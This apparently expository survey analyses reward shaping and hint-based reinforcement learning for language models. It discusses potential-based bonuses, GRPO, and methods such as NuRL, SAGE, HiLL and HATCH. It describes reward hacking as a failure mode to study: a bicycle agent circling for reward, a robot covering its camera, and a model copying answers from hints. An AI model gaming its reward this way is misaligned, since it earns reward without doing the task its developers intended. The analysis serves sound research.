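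A property that holds for most inputs but fails badly for a few is more dangerous. Rotating a handwritten 0 or 8 by 180 degrees leaves the label unchanged, but rotating a 6 produces a 9. If a digit classifier were trained to ignore this rotation, the mistake would be visible with many labelled 6s and 9s in the training data, because the task loss would stop falling. Without those exceptions in the data, the loss would not reveal the mistake.

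### Extra rewards and the circling bicycle

In reinforcement learning, the target is a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions. The program, or *agent*, observes the current *state* of its environment, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected *return*, the discounted sum of all rewards. A reward $i$ steps in the future is multiplied by $\gamma^i$, where $\gamma$ is at most 1. Adding rewards to speed up training is called *reward shaping*.

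Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The agent was rewarded for the part of each circle that led towards the goal and was not penalised for the rest.

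Circling was a better policy for the reward the agent received, so more training or better exploration would not have stopped it and might have made it more efficient.

### The bonus that cancels itself

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which might estimate how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, add

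$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward. Their theorem states that the policies that are optimal with this bonus are exactly the policies that are optimal without it. The potential can be any function of the state, including a badly wrong one.

The proof adds up the bonuses along a sequence of states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. Let $r_i$ be the original reward at step $i$ and $U$ the original return. The new return is

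$$
\begin{aligned}
U_\Phi &= \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i\big[r_i + \gamma\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\big] \\
&= U + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma^i\Phi(s_i) - \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i\Phi(s_i) \\
&= U + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).
\end{aligned}
$$

In this telescoping sum, every potential between the first state and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The agent cannot influence $\Phi(s_0)$ because it has not acted yet. If $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ is zero, the bonus therefore shifts every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. The equation holds for every possible sequence, so it also holds on average when outcomes are random.

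If the task never ends, the last term vanishes as $N$ grows, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the task does end, the final state must have a potential of zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example where this condition is broken. An agent chooses between two final states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Ignoring the starting potential, which both options share, the totals with the bonus are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$. The agent therefore prefers the state with no reward whenever $\gamma$ exceeds $10/99$, or about 0.1. When a time limit cuts an attempt short, the state where it stops also needs a potential of zero on that occasion, though it can keep its usual potential when the agent only passes through it.

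### A loop with three states

Suppose an agent starts in state A and can move to B and then to C. From C it can either finish, for a reward of 10, or return to A, for no reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, finishing on the first lap has a return of $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$, and circling forever has a return of 0.

With a naive bonus of 2 for each forward move, from A to B and from B to C, finishing is worth $2 + 1.8 + 8.1 = 11.9$. Circling earns $2 + 1.8 = 3.8$ per lap, and each lap counts $0.9^3 = 0.729$ times as much as the one before, so circling forever is worth $3.8/(1 - 0.729) \approx 14.0$. The agent therefore does better by never reaching the goal, as the bicycle agent did.

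We can replace the naive bonus with one based on potentials of 0 for A, 2 for B, 4 for C and 0 for the final state. The forward moves earn $0.9 \times 2 - 0 = 1.8$ and $0.9 \times 4 - 2 = 1.6$, so the agent still gets early encouragement. Leaving C gives a bonus of $-4$, whether the agent finishes or goes back. The discounted bonuses over one lap now sum to $1.8 + 0.9 \times 1.6 - 0.81 \times 4 = 0$, while finishing gives $1.8 + 1.44 + 0.81 \times (10 - 4) = 8.1$, the same as with no bonus.

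| Bonus | Return for finishing | Return for circling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 0 |
| 2 for each forward move | 11.9 | 14.0 |
| Potentials 0, 2, 4 for A, B, C | 8.1 | 0 |
| Potentials 5, 0, −50 for A, B, C | 3.1 | −5 |

The last row uses potentials that discourage the agent from going forward. Moving from B to C incurs a penalty of 45, which the agent recovers only by leaving C. Both returns fall by 5, the potential of A, so finishing remains 8.1 better than circling. In a larger environment, an agent might avoid such a penalty for a long time, so a bad potential can greatly delay learning even though it doesn't change the optimum.

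Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains this intuitively. Many algorithms store an estimate of the return for each action in each state and correct it with experience. Adding a potential-based bonus leads to the same corrections as starting these estimates at the values of the potential. The bonus therefore acts as a first guess, and a wrong one takes time to correct. Klassen points out that the ideal guess is the true value of each state under the best policy, because the learner then has almost nothing left to learn.

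### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless we assume something about the environment, any change to the reward other than a potential-based one or a positive rescaling may lead to worse policies. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), every bonus that is not potential-based changes the optimal policy in some environment.

Other bonuses can still be harmless in particular environments. In the loop, a naive bonus of 1 per forward move makes finishing worth 10.0 and circling 7.0, so the best policy stays the same. But if the final reward were 5 instead of 10, the same bonus would make circling better, at 7.0 compared with about 6.0. Someone who knows the environment well can check whether such a bonus is safe. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies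 of a given task, which is larger than the set that is safe in every task. A developer who knows too little about the environment to check is left with the potential form.

### Bonuses written by language models

The form of the bonus matters more now that developers ask language models to write it, because it may contain terms nobody has thought through. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward code for small grid worlds, without requiring a potential. In one of these, DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It succeeded in 2.3% of attempts without a bonus and in 58.3% with the model's first version, though results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 47 points). One version gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.

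Wang and colleagues then ran short tests of each bonus and gave the language model the results and warnings about common mistakes, letting it revise the bonus up to three times. Success on DoorKey-8×8 rose to 97.6%. But in a world with a gap in a wall of lava, the agent did best with no bonus, at 64.4%, compared with 38.2% with the first version and 54.4% after revision. It is also unclear whether revising helps. When the prompt for a single attempt included the same environment description and warnings, none of six comparisons showed a difference that survived correction for multiple testing.

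One of the automatic checks flags a high reward with a low success rate. It can catch circling because the grid world records whether the agent reached the goal separately from the reward. If the developers' measure of success were ambiguous, the check's results would be ambiguous too.

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use a small vision-language model's judgement only as a potential. They show the model pairs of images from a simulated robot task, such as opening a drawer, and ask which image is closer to the goal. A network learns a score from these answers. The potential is that score mapped to between 0 and 0.9, and it is set to zero in final states, so reaching the goal, which earns a reward of 1, still brings a net gain. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, used such a score as the reward itself, so wrong answers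 could change the agent's objective. When the score is used as a potential, the same errors can only slow learning. Müller and Kudenko report faster learning on two sets of simulated robot tasks, even though the model often labels pairs wrongly.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, take the potential from a language model's estimate of progress. They argue that the optimal policies stay the same however wrong the estimates are, but they don't claim that learning is faster. In a test world with three states, the best policy was the same under four different potentials, including one 10 to 20 times as large as the rewards.

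Their check seems to omit the condition that final states have zero potential. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report that the best return drops from 0.90 to 0.71. The formula gives 0.71 only if the final state keeps its potential of 1, since $0.90 - 1 + 0.9^2 = 0.71$. If the final state's potential were zero, the result would be −0.10. The omission happened to be harmless for the four potentials they tried. But if the final state had a potential of −2 and the others had 0, the return from finishing would be $0.90 - 1.62 = -0.72$, while the return from moving back and forth between the first two states forever would be about −0.47, so the agent would never finish. The guarantee covers arbitrarily bad scores from a language model only if the software replaces the final state's score with zero at the end of each attempt.

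### Why the safe bonus cannot settle an ambiguity

A potential-based bonus shifts every policy's return from the same starting state by the same amount. This makes it safe, but it also means the bonus cannot correct a reward that ranks the wrong behaviour first. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 10 when its camera sees no dirt. It can clean the floor in three steps or cover the camera in one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, covering the camera is worth 10 and cleaning is worth 8.1, and every valid potential leaves that difference of 1.9 unchanged.

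If covering the camera also took three steps, both policies would be worth 8.1 and both would remain optimal. A potential might still affect which one the robot learns, because it favours some states early in learning. One that rises as the floor gets cleaner would probably lead the robot to cleaning first, and nothing would then push it to switch. But one that rises as the picture gets darker would lead it to cover the camera. This would not violate the theorem, which guarantees only that the robot ends up with an optimal policy, and covering the camera is optimal here even though it is the wrong behaviour.

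In general, no guidance can both settle the ambiguity and be safe regardless of what the developers want. Suppose two models fit the training data equally well, and two teams train on that same data but want different models. Guidance that makes training choose the first team's model would also make it choose that model for the second team, for whom it is wrong.

Petryk and colleagues provide a real example of two such projects. They trained one classifier to identify birds and another to identify backgrounds, using photographs in which bird and background always agreed. Swapping the phrases given to CLIP would have pushed each classifier towards the other's task.

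Guidance based on a known property is safe only if the property is true. For example, "Replacing the background does not change the label" is true in the bird project but false in the background project. If the developers are mistaken about the property, the form of the loss gives no protection. The potential-based bonus does not need such knowledge because it does not change the ranking of policies.

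### Fading the guidance out

If guidance might be wrong, it seems sensible to use it early and then reduce $\lambda$ to zero, so that training ends on the task loss alone. This works when the task loss can correct the mistakes that the guidance caused. Developers also gradually remove hints from language models' prompts during training, partly because the hints will be absent when the models are used.

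In the two-feature model, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the labels perfectly, so the task loss does not favour one such pair over another. With $\lambda = 1$ and 70% of the marks wrong, training ends with a weight of about 0.25 on the intended feature and 0.58 on the shortcut. If we then remove the guidance and continue training, the task loss raises both weights equally until they add up to 1, at about $(0.33, 0.67)$. The model now fits the labels perfectly, but the intended feature's weight is still 0.33 below the shortcut's, so the model still gets every example wrong when the shortcut reverses. For the same reason, a model that correct marks have led to $(1, 0)$ stays there after the guidance is removed.

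Fading can also undo good guidance. If the intended feature is noisy and the shortcut is not, relying on the shortcut gives a lower task loss, so the weight on the intended feature approaches zero as $\lambda$ does, even if every feature was marked correctly. A classifier that learned to ignore ink marks could therefore learn to use them again once the penalty is gone.

### Using guidance only when it agrees with the task

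Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, decide at each training step whether to use the guidance. Let $G$ be the gradient of the task loss with respect to the weights and $V$ the gradient of the guidance loss. The cosine of the angle between them is positive if a small step that lowers the guidance loss also lowers the task loss. Their update, with step size $\alpha$, is

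$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\Big(G + V\max\big(0, \cos(G, V)\big)\Big).$$

A simpler version includes $V$ in full when the cosine is at least zero and leaves it out otherwise.

In their one-dimensional illustration, the task loss is $(\theta - 10)^2$ and the guidance loss is $\theta^2$. At $\theta = -20$, gradient descent on either loss increases $\theta$, so the guidance speeds up learning. At $\theta = 5$, the two losses push $\theta$ in opposite directions, so the rule ignores the guidance. Adding the two losses would leave $\theta$ at 5, whereas the rule lets it reach 10. Du and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, training converges to a point where the gradient of the task loss is zero. They do not guarantee faster convergence, and they give examples in which it is slower.

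They also tested the rule on 1,000 pairs of grid worlds. A teacher learned in a world with rewards of 5 and 10, and a student then learned in a copy without the rewards of 10, so the teacher's advice was partly out of date. After 10,000 steps, students that used only their own rewards scored slightly above 1 point, students that only imitated the teacher scored 0, and students that added the two signals together scored 1. Students that used the agreement rule scored 3 on average. But when the teacher was perfect, the rule did worse than adding the signals, because noisy gradients made the two signals seem to disagree even when the advice was good.

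In the grid worlds, the student's rewards contained evidence about when the teacher was wrong. In the two-feature model, the task gradient always points along $(1, 1)$, because the task loss depends only on the sum of the weights. Guidance that shifts weight from the shortcut to the intended feature points along $(1, -1)$, and guidance that does the opposite points along $(-1, 1)$. Both are perpendicular to the task gradient, so their cosine with it is exactly zero. The weighted rule discards both, and the simpler version accepts both in full. In a real network, noise would move the cosine slightly above or below zero, regardless of which guidance is right.

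The rule can even block correct guidance that does more than shift weight. Suppose training starts at $(0, 0)$ with a penalty on the squared shortcut weight. While the model still underfits, reducing the task loss raises both weights and reducing the penalty lowers $w_2$, so the cosine is negative and the rule excludes the penalty. With small steps, training approaches $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, as it would with no guidance. The rule would also exclude a wrong penalty on $w_1$.

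The agreement test becomes informative if developers compute $G$ on examples where the shortcut fails. With $x_2 = -y$, the task loss is $(1 - w_1 + w_2)^2$, and at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ the step that lowers it points along $(1, -1)$. Correct guidance then has a cosine of 1 and the opposite guidance has a cosine of −1. But this requires labels for such examples, and developers who have enough of them could train on them directly.

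## Does learning with hints last when the hints are removed?

Language models learn to solve mathematics problems partly by trial and error. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. If every solution fails, the model has no successes to learn from, but developers can add hints that help it sometimes succeed. Users won't supply these hints, so the training is only worthwhile if the model also gets better at solving problems without them.

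### Why the hardest problems produce no update

Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of $G$ solutions, often eight. Solution $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO turns these rewards into *advantages*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

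If one of eight solutions is correct, then $\bar r = 0.125$ and $\sigma \approx 0.33$. The correct solution has an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the model. The same happens when all eight are correct, but that matters less because the model can already solve the problem.

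Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. The chance that a group contains both correct and wrong solutions is

$$s(p) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

With $G = 8$, this is 99% for $p = 0.5$ but only 7.7% for $p = 0.01$. The model would need about 13 groups of attempts at the harder problem to get one useful update.

In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) counted how many of 15,000 problems gave a model nothing to learn from because it never produced a correct solution during a whole GRPO run. The share was 40.2% for Llama-3.2-3B, 10.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3% for Qwen3-4B, so the need for hints depends on how hard the problems are for the particular model.

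A hint raises the chance of success from $p$ to $p_h$ by changing the input, whereas reward shaping adds bonuses to the reward. If a model stored separate probabilities for each prompt, training it on a problem with a hint would not affect how it handles the same problem without one. A neural network uses the same weights for both prompts, so some of the improvement usually carries over, but the reward doesn't determine how much. A model that can solve a problem with or without the hint earns the same reward on hinted prompts as one that needs the hint. The target behaviour is underspecified again because the training input differs from the input in use.

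### What to put in a hint

Some hints are *solution prefixes*, the opening steps of a correct solution. Others name a strategy or theorem and leave the steps to the model. Hints can come from a stronger model, usually called a teacher, or from the model being trained. When the model being trained writes a hint, it is given the correct answer or a full solution, which it doesn't have when it attempts the problem.

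*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of hint and found that the more a hint disclosed, the less the model learned. Abstract cues worked best, followed by the first quarter of a solution, then an explanation of why the answer is correct. Stating the answer worked worst. The model learned to copy it from the prompt, which earned full reward in training but was useless without the hint.

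The NuRL method first trains the model with ordinary GRPO until it stops improving. After that, it adds a hint only when all eight attempts at a problem fail, and shows the hint in seven of eight new attempts. On six benchmarks, the average accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B was 35.9% with GRPO alone, 37.5% with abstract hints the model wrote itself and 39.3% with hints from OpenAI's o4-mini. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 79.3%, 80.1% and 80.7%. The comparison is fair to GRPO alone, which made 16 attempts at every problem, at least as many as NuRL.

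Training with badly timed hints gave lower accuracy than training without hints. On MATH 500, a set of competition problems, Llama scored 56.9% with GRPO alone and 58.0% with NuRL. It scored 53.1% when every problem came with a hint in the second stage, and 56.1% when hints for failed problems were available from the start.

Chen and colleagues also argue that hints extend the range of problems a model can solve. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Llama answered 63.6% of the questions correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts with GRPO, 69.7% with its own hints, and 95.2% with the teacher's. But each question has only four options, so a model that guessed at random 1,024 times would almost certainly get every question right at least once. The increase may therefore partly reflect more varied guessing.

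Liao and colleagues' method, SAGE, has the model write new hints throughout training, based on a reference solution. The model first tries each problem without a hint, then with up to three levels of increasingly informative hints until an attempt succeeds. On six mathematics benchmarks, SAGE beat GRPO by 2.0 points for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3 for Qwen3-4B. The share of problems that Llama never solved in training fell from 40.2% to 30.0%.

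In a separate experiment with problems that Qwen3-4B had never solved, Liao and colleagues tested whether new hints help only because they are more varied. Choosing from ten hints written before training was 0.9 points better than always using the same one, but 2.0 points worse than writing new hints as the model changed.

Chen and colleagues got better results with hints from a teacher, whereas in Liao and colleagues' experiments SAGE beat a method that used hints from the much stronger GPT-5.2. *Teach to Learn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) helps reconcile these findings by separating the effect of who writes the hints from the effect of when they are written. For Qwen3-8B, keeping the hints up to date mattered more than having a stronger model write them. Average accuracy was 48.1% with the model's own hints written before training, 48.8% with a larger model's hints written before training,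 and 50.2% with the model's own hints written during training.

*KnowRL* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the smallest set of facts that helps. DeepSeek-R1 extracts the mathematical principles needed for each problem, about six, from a correct solution. The researchers then measure a small model's accuracy with different subsets and keep the best one, usually three or four principles. Choosing principles one at a time works badly because they interact. The researchers examined groups of principles where removing any one alone did no harm or helped. Typically, in 40% to 60% of cases, removing the whole group gave lower accuracy than the average single removal.

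After training with these hints, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 60.5% to 70.1% when tested without hints. This gain includes the general benefit of reinforcement learning, and a model of the same size trained with a simple recipe and no hints scored 68.6%. The paper's highest figure, 74.2%, comes from tests with hints. Yu and colleagues made those hints from correct solutions to the test problems and selected them by accuracy on the same problems, so users could not expect this result on new problems.

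### Keeping or dropping the hint in the update

Once a hinted attempt succeeds, developers have to decide whether to keep the hint in the prompt when they update the model. If they keep it, training makes the solution more likely when the hint is present, and any improvement without it depends on generalisation. Removing the hint trains the model to produce the solution from the problem alone, which is what users need.

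Removing the hint for the update causes a mismatch, because GRPO's update is meant for solutions generated from the same prompt that it uses. In Liao and colleagues' test on hard problems, Qwen3-4B scored 59.2% when the update kept the hint and 56.5% when it didn't.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beacon*, remove the hint but correct for the mismatch. Their model answers questions about images and can write code to crop or measure them. When all eight attempts fail, it receives a hint from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has first solved the problem. The update then uses the original prompt $x$ instead of the hinted prompt $x^h$, and weights each token (a word or part of a word) by the ratio

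$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, \dots)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x^h, \dots)},$$

where $\pi(y_t \mid \cdot)$ is the probability of token $y_t$ given the prompt and the preceding text. On its own, this ratio has a drawback. If a token had a probability of 0.5 with the hint and 0.01 without it, its weight is 0.02, so the steps that the hint made possible have the least influence on the update. Liao and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle whether a corrected version can work, because the variant they describe simply dropped the hint.

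### A model that learns to write hints

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to write the hints. The method, HiLL, keeps the hint in the update and tries to choose hints whose benefit will last once they are removed. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, the hint writer, which starts as Qwen3-4B, is given the problem, one of the failed attempts and a reference solution. It writes four hints, and the model in training makes eight attempts with each. HiLL scores the hints, updates the model on the attempts made with the highest-scoring hint, and uses all four scores to train the hint writer with GRPO.

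The first part of a hint's score, $s(\hat p_h)$, depends on $\hat p_h$, the share of hinted attempts that succeed, and is highest when that share is one half. A hint writer trained on this part alone could do the difficult step for the model. Xia and colleagues contrast "try factoring the left-hand side" with a hint that gives the factors of $x^2 - 5x + 6$. Both can lead to a correct answer, but the second leaves the model with little to practise.

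The second part therefore penalises *hint reliance*. For a problem $q$, a hint $h$ and a solution $\tau$, this is

$$\rho(\tau) = \log \pi(\tau \mid q + h) - \log \pi(\tau \mid q).$$

It is zero if the solution is equally likely with and without the hint, and about 2.3 if the hint makes it ten times as likely. Let $\rho_c$ be the average over correct solutions written with the hint. Xia and colleagues prove that

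$$\rho_c = \log\frac{p_h}{p} + \mathrm{KL}\big(P_h(\cdot \mid \text{correct}) \,\Vert\, P(\cdot \mid \text{correct})\big),$$

where $P_h$ and $P$ are the distributions of solutions with and without the hint. The proof is short. The probability of any correct solution is the probability of being correct times the probability of that solution among the correct ones. Dividing the hinted version of this product by the unhinted one, taking logarithms and averaging gives the two terms.

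Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, one by algebra and one by geometry. Without a hint, the model finds them with probabilities 0.009 and 0.001, so $p = 0.01$. A hint that raises them to 0.45 and 0.05 gives $p_h = 0.5$ and keeps their proportions, so the KL term is zero and $\rho_c = \log 50 \approx 3.9$. A hint that raises them to 0.05 and 0.45 also gives $p_h = 0.5$, but it mostly leads to the geometric solution, which the model would rarely have found without it. The KL term is then about 1.8, and $\rho_c \approx 5.7$.

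Since a KL divergence is never negative, the identity also gives a bound:

$$p \ge p_h \, e^{-\rho_c}.$$

### What the bound leaves open

Xia and colleagues present this as a result about transfer, arguing that lower reliance guarantees more success without the hint. But $p$ and $p_h$ both describe the model before the update, so the bound only relates the model's existing success rates with and without the hint. It doesn't show that training increases $p$, which is the purpose of the training.

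The bound also rules out the most attractive kind of hint, one that helps greatly but has low reliance. For example, if $p = 0.01$ and $p_h = 0.5$, reliance must be at least 3.9. If a hint has zero reliance and half of the hinted attempts succeed, at least half of the unhinted attempts must succeed too. The chance of eight unhinted attempts all failing would then be at most 1 in 256, so HiLL would hardly ever ask for a hint on such a problem.

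Solutions the model might have written without the hint are still plausibly easier for it to learn to produce once the hint is removed, but this is a hypothesis about how training generalises and doesn't follow from the bound.

HiLL also uses a different quantity in practice. It divides each solution's reliance by the number of tokens to get an average $\hat\rho_c$, and scores a valid hint as

$$R = s(\hat p_h)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(\hat\rho_c, 0)}{0.3}\right).$$

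The bound doesn't hold for the per-token average. If the solutions in the example are 500 tokens long, a total reliance of 3.9 averages 0.0078 per token. Putting that number in the bound would imply that $p$ is at least 0.496, but it is actually 0.01. The penalty is also tiny, since the exponential is 0.97.

Reliance has to be much larger to reduce a hint's score substantially, for example 0.1 per token, or 50 for the whole solution. With $p = 0.01$ and $p_h = 0.5$, only 3.9 of that 50 would come from the higher success rate, and the other 46 would come from the KL term. In such cases, the penalty mainly discourages solutions that the model would not have written in that form without the hint.

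Superficial wording can change how much a model relies on a hint, even when the mathematics stays the same. Xia and colleagues found that introducing the hint with a phrase such as "Here is a hint to help you" increased reliance, because the model then wrote things like "Given the hint", which it would be unlikely to write without one. They sensibly removed the phrase.

### Results and costs

The table shows average accuracy in per cent on tests without hints. "General" is the average of GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

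| Training | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8 | 37.8 | 46.7 |
| GRPO without hints | 21.9 | 41.1 | 47.4 |
| SAGE | 23.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 |
| HiLL without the reliance penalty | 23.7 | 42.7 | 49.2 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 44.2 | 51.0 |

HiLL beat GRPO by 3.1 points on mathematics for Qwen2.5-7B, and some of what the model learned with hints lasted without them. The reliance penalty added 1.5 of those points, compared with 0.9 points for Llama. With the penalty, reliance stayed low instead of rising steadily during training, and the hints became shorter and contained fewer formulas. This is reasonable evidence, independent of the bound, that penalising reliance helps.

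The exact gains are less certain because the figures for GRPO and SAGE come from Liao and colleagues' paper, although both teams used the same 15,000 problems and related code. Xia and colleagues also don't report the variation between training runs, which could account for differences of one or two points.

They also tested each model on the benchmarks themselves every 50 steps and reported the best of the ten results. If all ten had the same true accuracy and independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best result would be about 0.8 points too high on average. Liao and colleagues chose their checkpoints in the same way, so the differences between methods should be less distorted than the absolute figures, but this selection still favours methods whose accuracy fluctuates more.

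Each training step took about 2.6 times as long as with GRPO for Qwen2.5-7B, and 3.8 times as long for Llama, which failed more often and so needed more hints. SAGE took 2.3 times as long for Qwen2.5-7B. A developer choosing between these methods would want to know how plain GRPO performs with the same computation, for instance with more attempts per problem. With $p = 0.01$, going from 8 attempts to 21 raises the chance of a useful group from 7.7% to 19%.

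*Teach to Learn* separately tests HiLL with different models and training problems. The researchers chose checkpoints by accuracy on 200 held-out problems and averaged results over three runs. HiLL beat GRPO by 1.9 points for Qwen3-8B, 0.7 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.4 for Llama-3.2-1B. These gains were smaller than those in the original HiLL paper.

### A hint that nearly gives the answer away

Xia and colleagues illustrate the effect of the reliance penalty with a geometry problem. The task is to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides $AB = 33$ and $CD = 21$, other sides of 10 and 14, and acute angles at $A$ and $B$. Without the penalty, the hint writer produced 97 words of instructions for constructing a triangle and applying the law of cosines. With the penalty, it produced one 27-word sentence, tracing the diagonal to a triangle in which 14, 12 and 10 are in a "critical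 configuration" and adding that the angle gives "a result just above 25".

Xia and colleagues describe this as a high-level strategy that leaves the computation to the model. We can check it by solving the problem. Let $AD = 14$ and $BC = 10$, and draw a line from $D$ parallel to $BC$ that meets $AB$ at $E$. Then $DE = 10$ and $AE = 33 - 21 = 12$, so the law of cosines in triangle $ADE$ gives

$$\cos A = \frac{14^2 + 12^2 - 10^2}{2\cdot 14\cdot 12} = \frac{240}{336} = \frac57.$$

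Applying it again in triangle $ABD$ gives

$$BD^2 = 14^2 + 33^2 - 2\cdot 14\cdot 33\cdot\tfrac57 = 196 + 1089 - 660 = 625,$$

so $BD = 25$. The other diagonal is $\sqrt{1057} \approx 32.5$, so the answer is exactly 25.

The supposedly conceptual hint therefore nearly reveals the answer, and does so slightly incorrectly. It also contains the number 12, which is not in the problem and which the model would otherwise have to find by drawing the extra line. The instructions to the hint writer prohibited numerical values, and HiLL is supposed to reject hints that reveal the answer or key intermediate results, but it did not reject this one. The longer hint solves more of the problem for the model but describes a valid method.

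One attempt in eight succeeded with the short hint, and half succeeded with the long one. The first part of the score is 0.66 for the short hint and 0.99 for the long one, so the short hint scores higher only if its reliance is at least 0.12 per token lower. This is possible even though the short hint reveals the answer. A model might ignore the vague phrase "critical configuration", write the solution it would have written anyway, and use the number only to choose between results. Almost every token would then be about as likely without the hint.

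One example doesn't show how often this happens. The paper's other example of a short hint, which advises the model to introduce a parameter and then eliminate it, is conceptual. But a short hint with few formulas isn't necessarily abstract.

### Reducing the influence of hints during training

According to *Teach to Learn*, training with hints can come to favour solving problems with hints over solving them without, which the paper calls *hinted reward shift*. While there are problems the model can't solve without a hint, only the hinted attempts at those problems have nonzero advantages, so hinted attempts keep influencing the weights. In an experiment with Qwen3-8B, using several hints for each failed problem improved accuracy on problems given without hints faster at first, but accuracy later declined. With one hint per problem, accuracy rose more slowly but kept rising.

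In the same study, the gradients from hinted and plain attempts were often nearly perpendicular, so an update that improved one did little for the other. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Comparing this angle with the angle between gradients from two batches of plain problems would show whether hints make the difference.

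Their method, HATCH, uses a single model to solve problems and write hints. It writes four hints for each failed problem and makes eight attempts with each, so the number of hinted attempts can become very large. If 40% of problems fail, there are on average 12.8 hinted attempts for every 8 plain ones. HATCH therefore multiplies the advantages of hinted attempts by a weight

$$\beta = \min\!\left(1,\; \kappa \Big(\frac{n}{n+m}\Big)^{\gamma}\right),$$

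where $n$ is the recent share of problems on which all plain attempts fail, $m$ is the share with mixed results, and $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ are settings. The best value of $\gamma$ was 5, which makes the weight fall quickly. Taking $\kappa = 1$ for illustration, the weight is 0.24 when 60% of problems fail and 20% are mixed, but only 0.007 when 30% fail and 50% are mixed.

The next table gives the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on nine mathematics benchmarks without hints.

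| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 47.6 |
| HiLL | 49.4 |
| HATCH with a constant weight | 45.0 |
| HATCH with a weight that falls linearly | 48.3 |
| HATCH with a weight that falls exponentially in stages | 51.3 |
| HATCH with the weight $\beta$ | 53.8 |

With a constant weight, the model ended up 2.6 points worse than a model trained without hints. This is the strongest evidence for the paper's claim, and it agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that hints on every problem do harm. But permanent hints aren't always harmful, since HiLL beat GRPO without fading its hints on a schedule. This may be because HiLL trains on only one hint per failed problem and stops using hints on a problem once an attempt without a hint succeeds. With the adaptive weight, extra hints helped. After 220 steps, accuracy was about 51% with two or four hints per problem and about 44%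 with one.

Part of HATCH's advantage comes from training the model to write hints. Without that training, accuracy was 50.2%. The hint-writing and solving updates change the same weights and can conflict, so HATCH removes the component of the hint-writing update that opposes the solving update. Without this removal, accuracy was 51.9%. Du and colleagues use a stricter rule that discards opposing guidance completely.

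Fading out the hints works here because, unlike in the two-feature model, the task's reward can correct a wrong preference. A model that needs hints gets wrong answers on problems without them and receives no reward. Once it solves some of these problems, GRPO can train it directly to solve problems without hints, which is what users need.

### Hints as part of the solution

Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, put hints in the text that the model learns to write instead of in its prompt. In their method, SPLICE, a large reasoning model writes solutions, and a tutor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has a reference solution. When the reasoning model gets stuck, the tutor deletes everything after the last useful paragraph and adds a hint in the reasoning model's style. If the model is still stuck, the hints get stronger, from naming the next goal to carrying out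 the step that is blocking it. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, then learns to imitate the finished solutions, including the hints.

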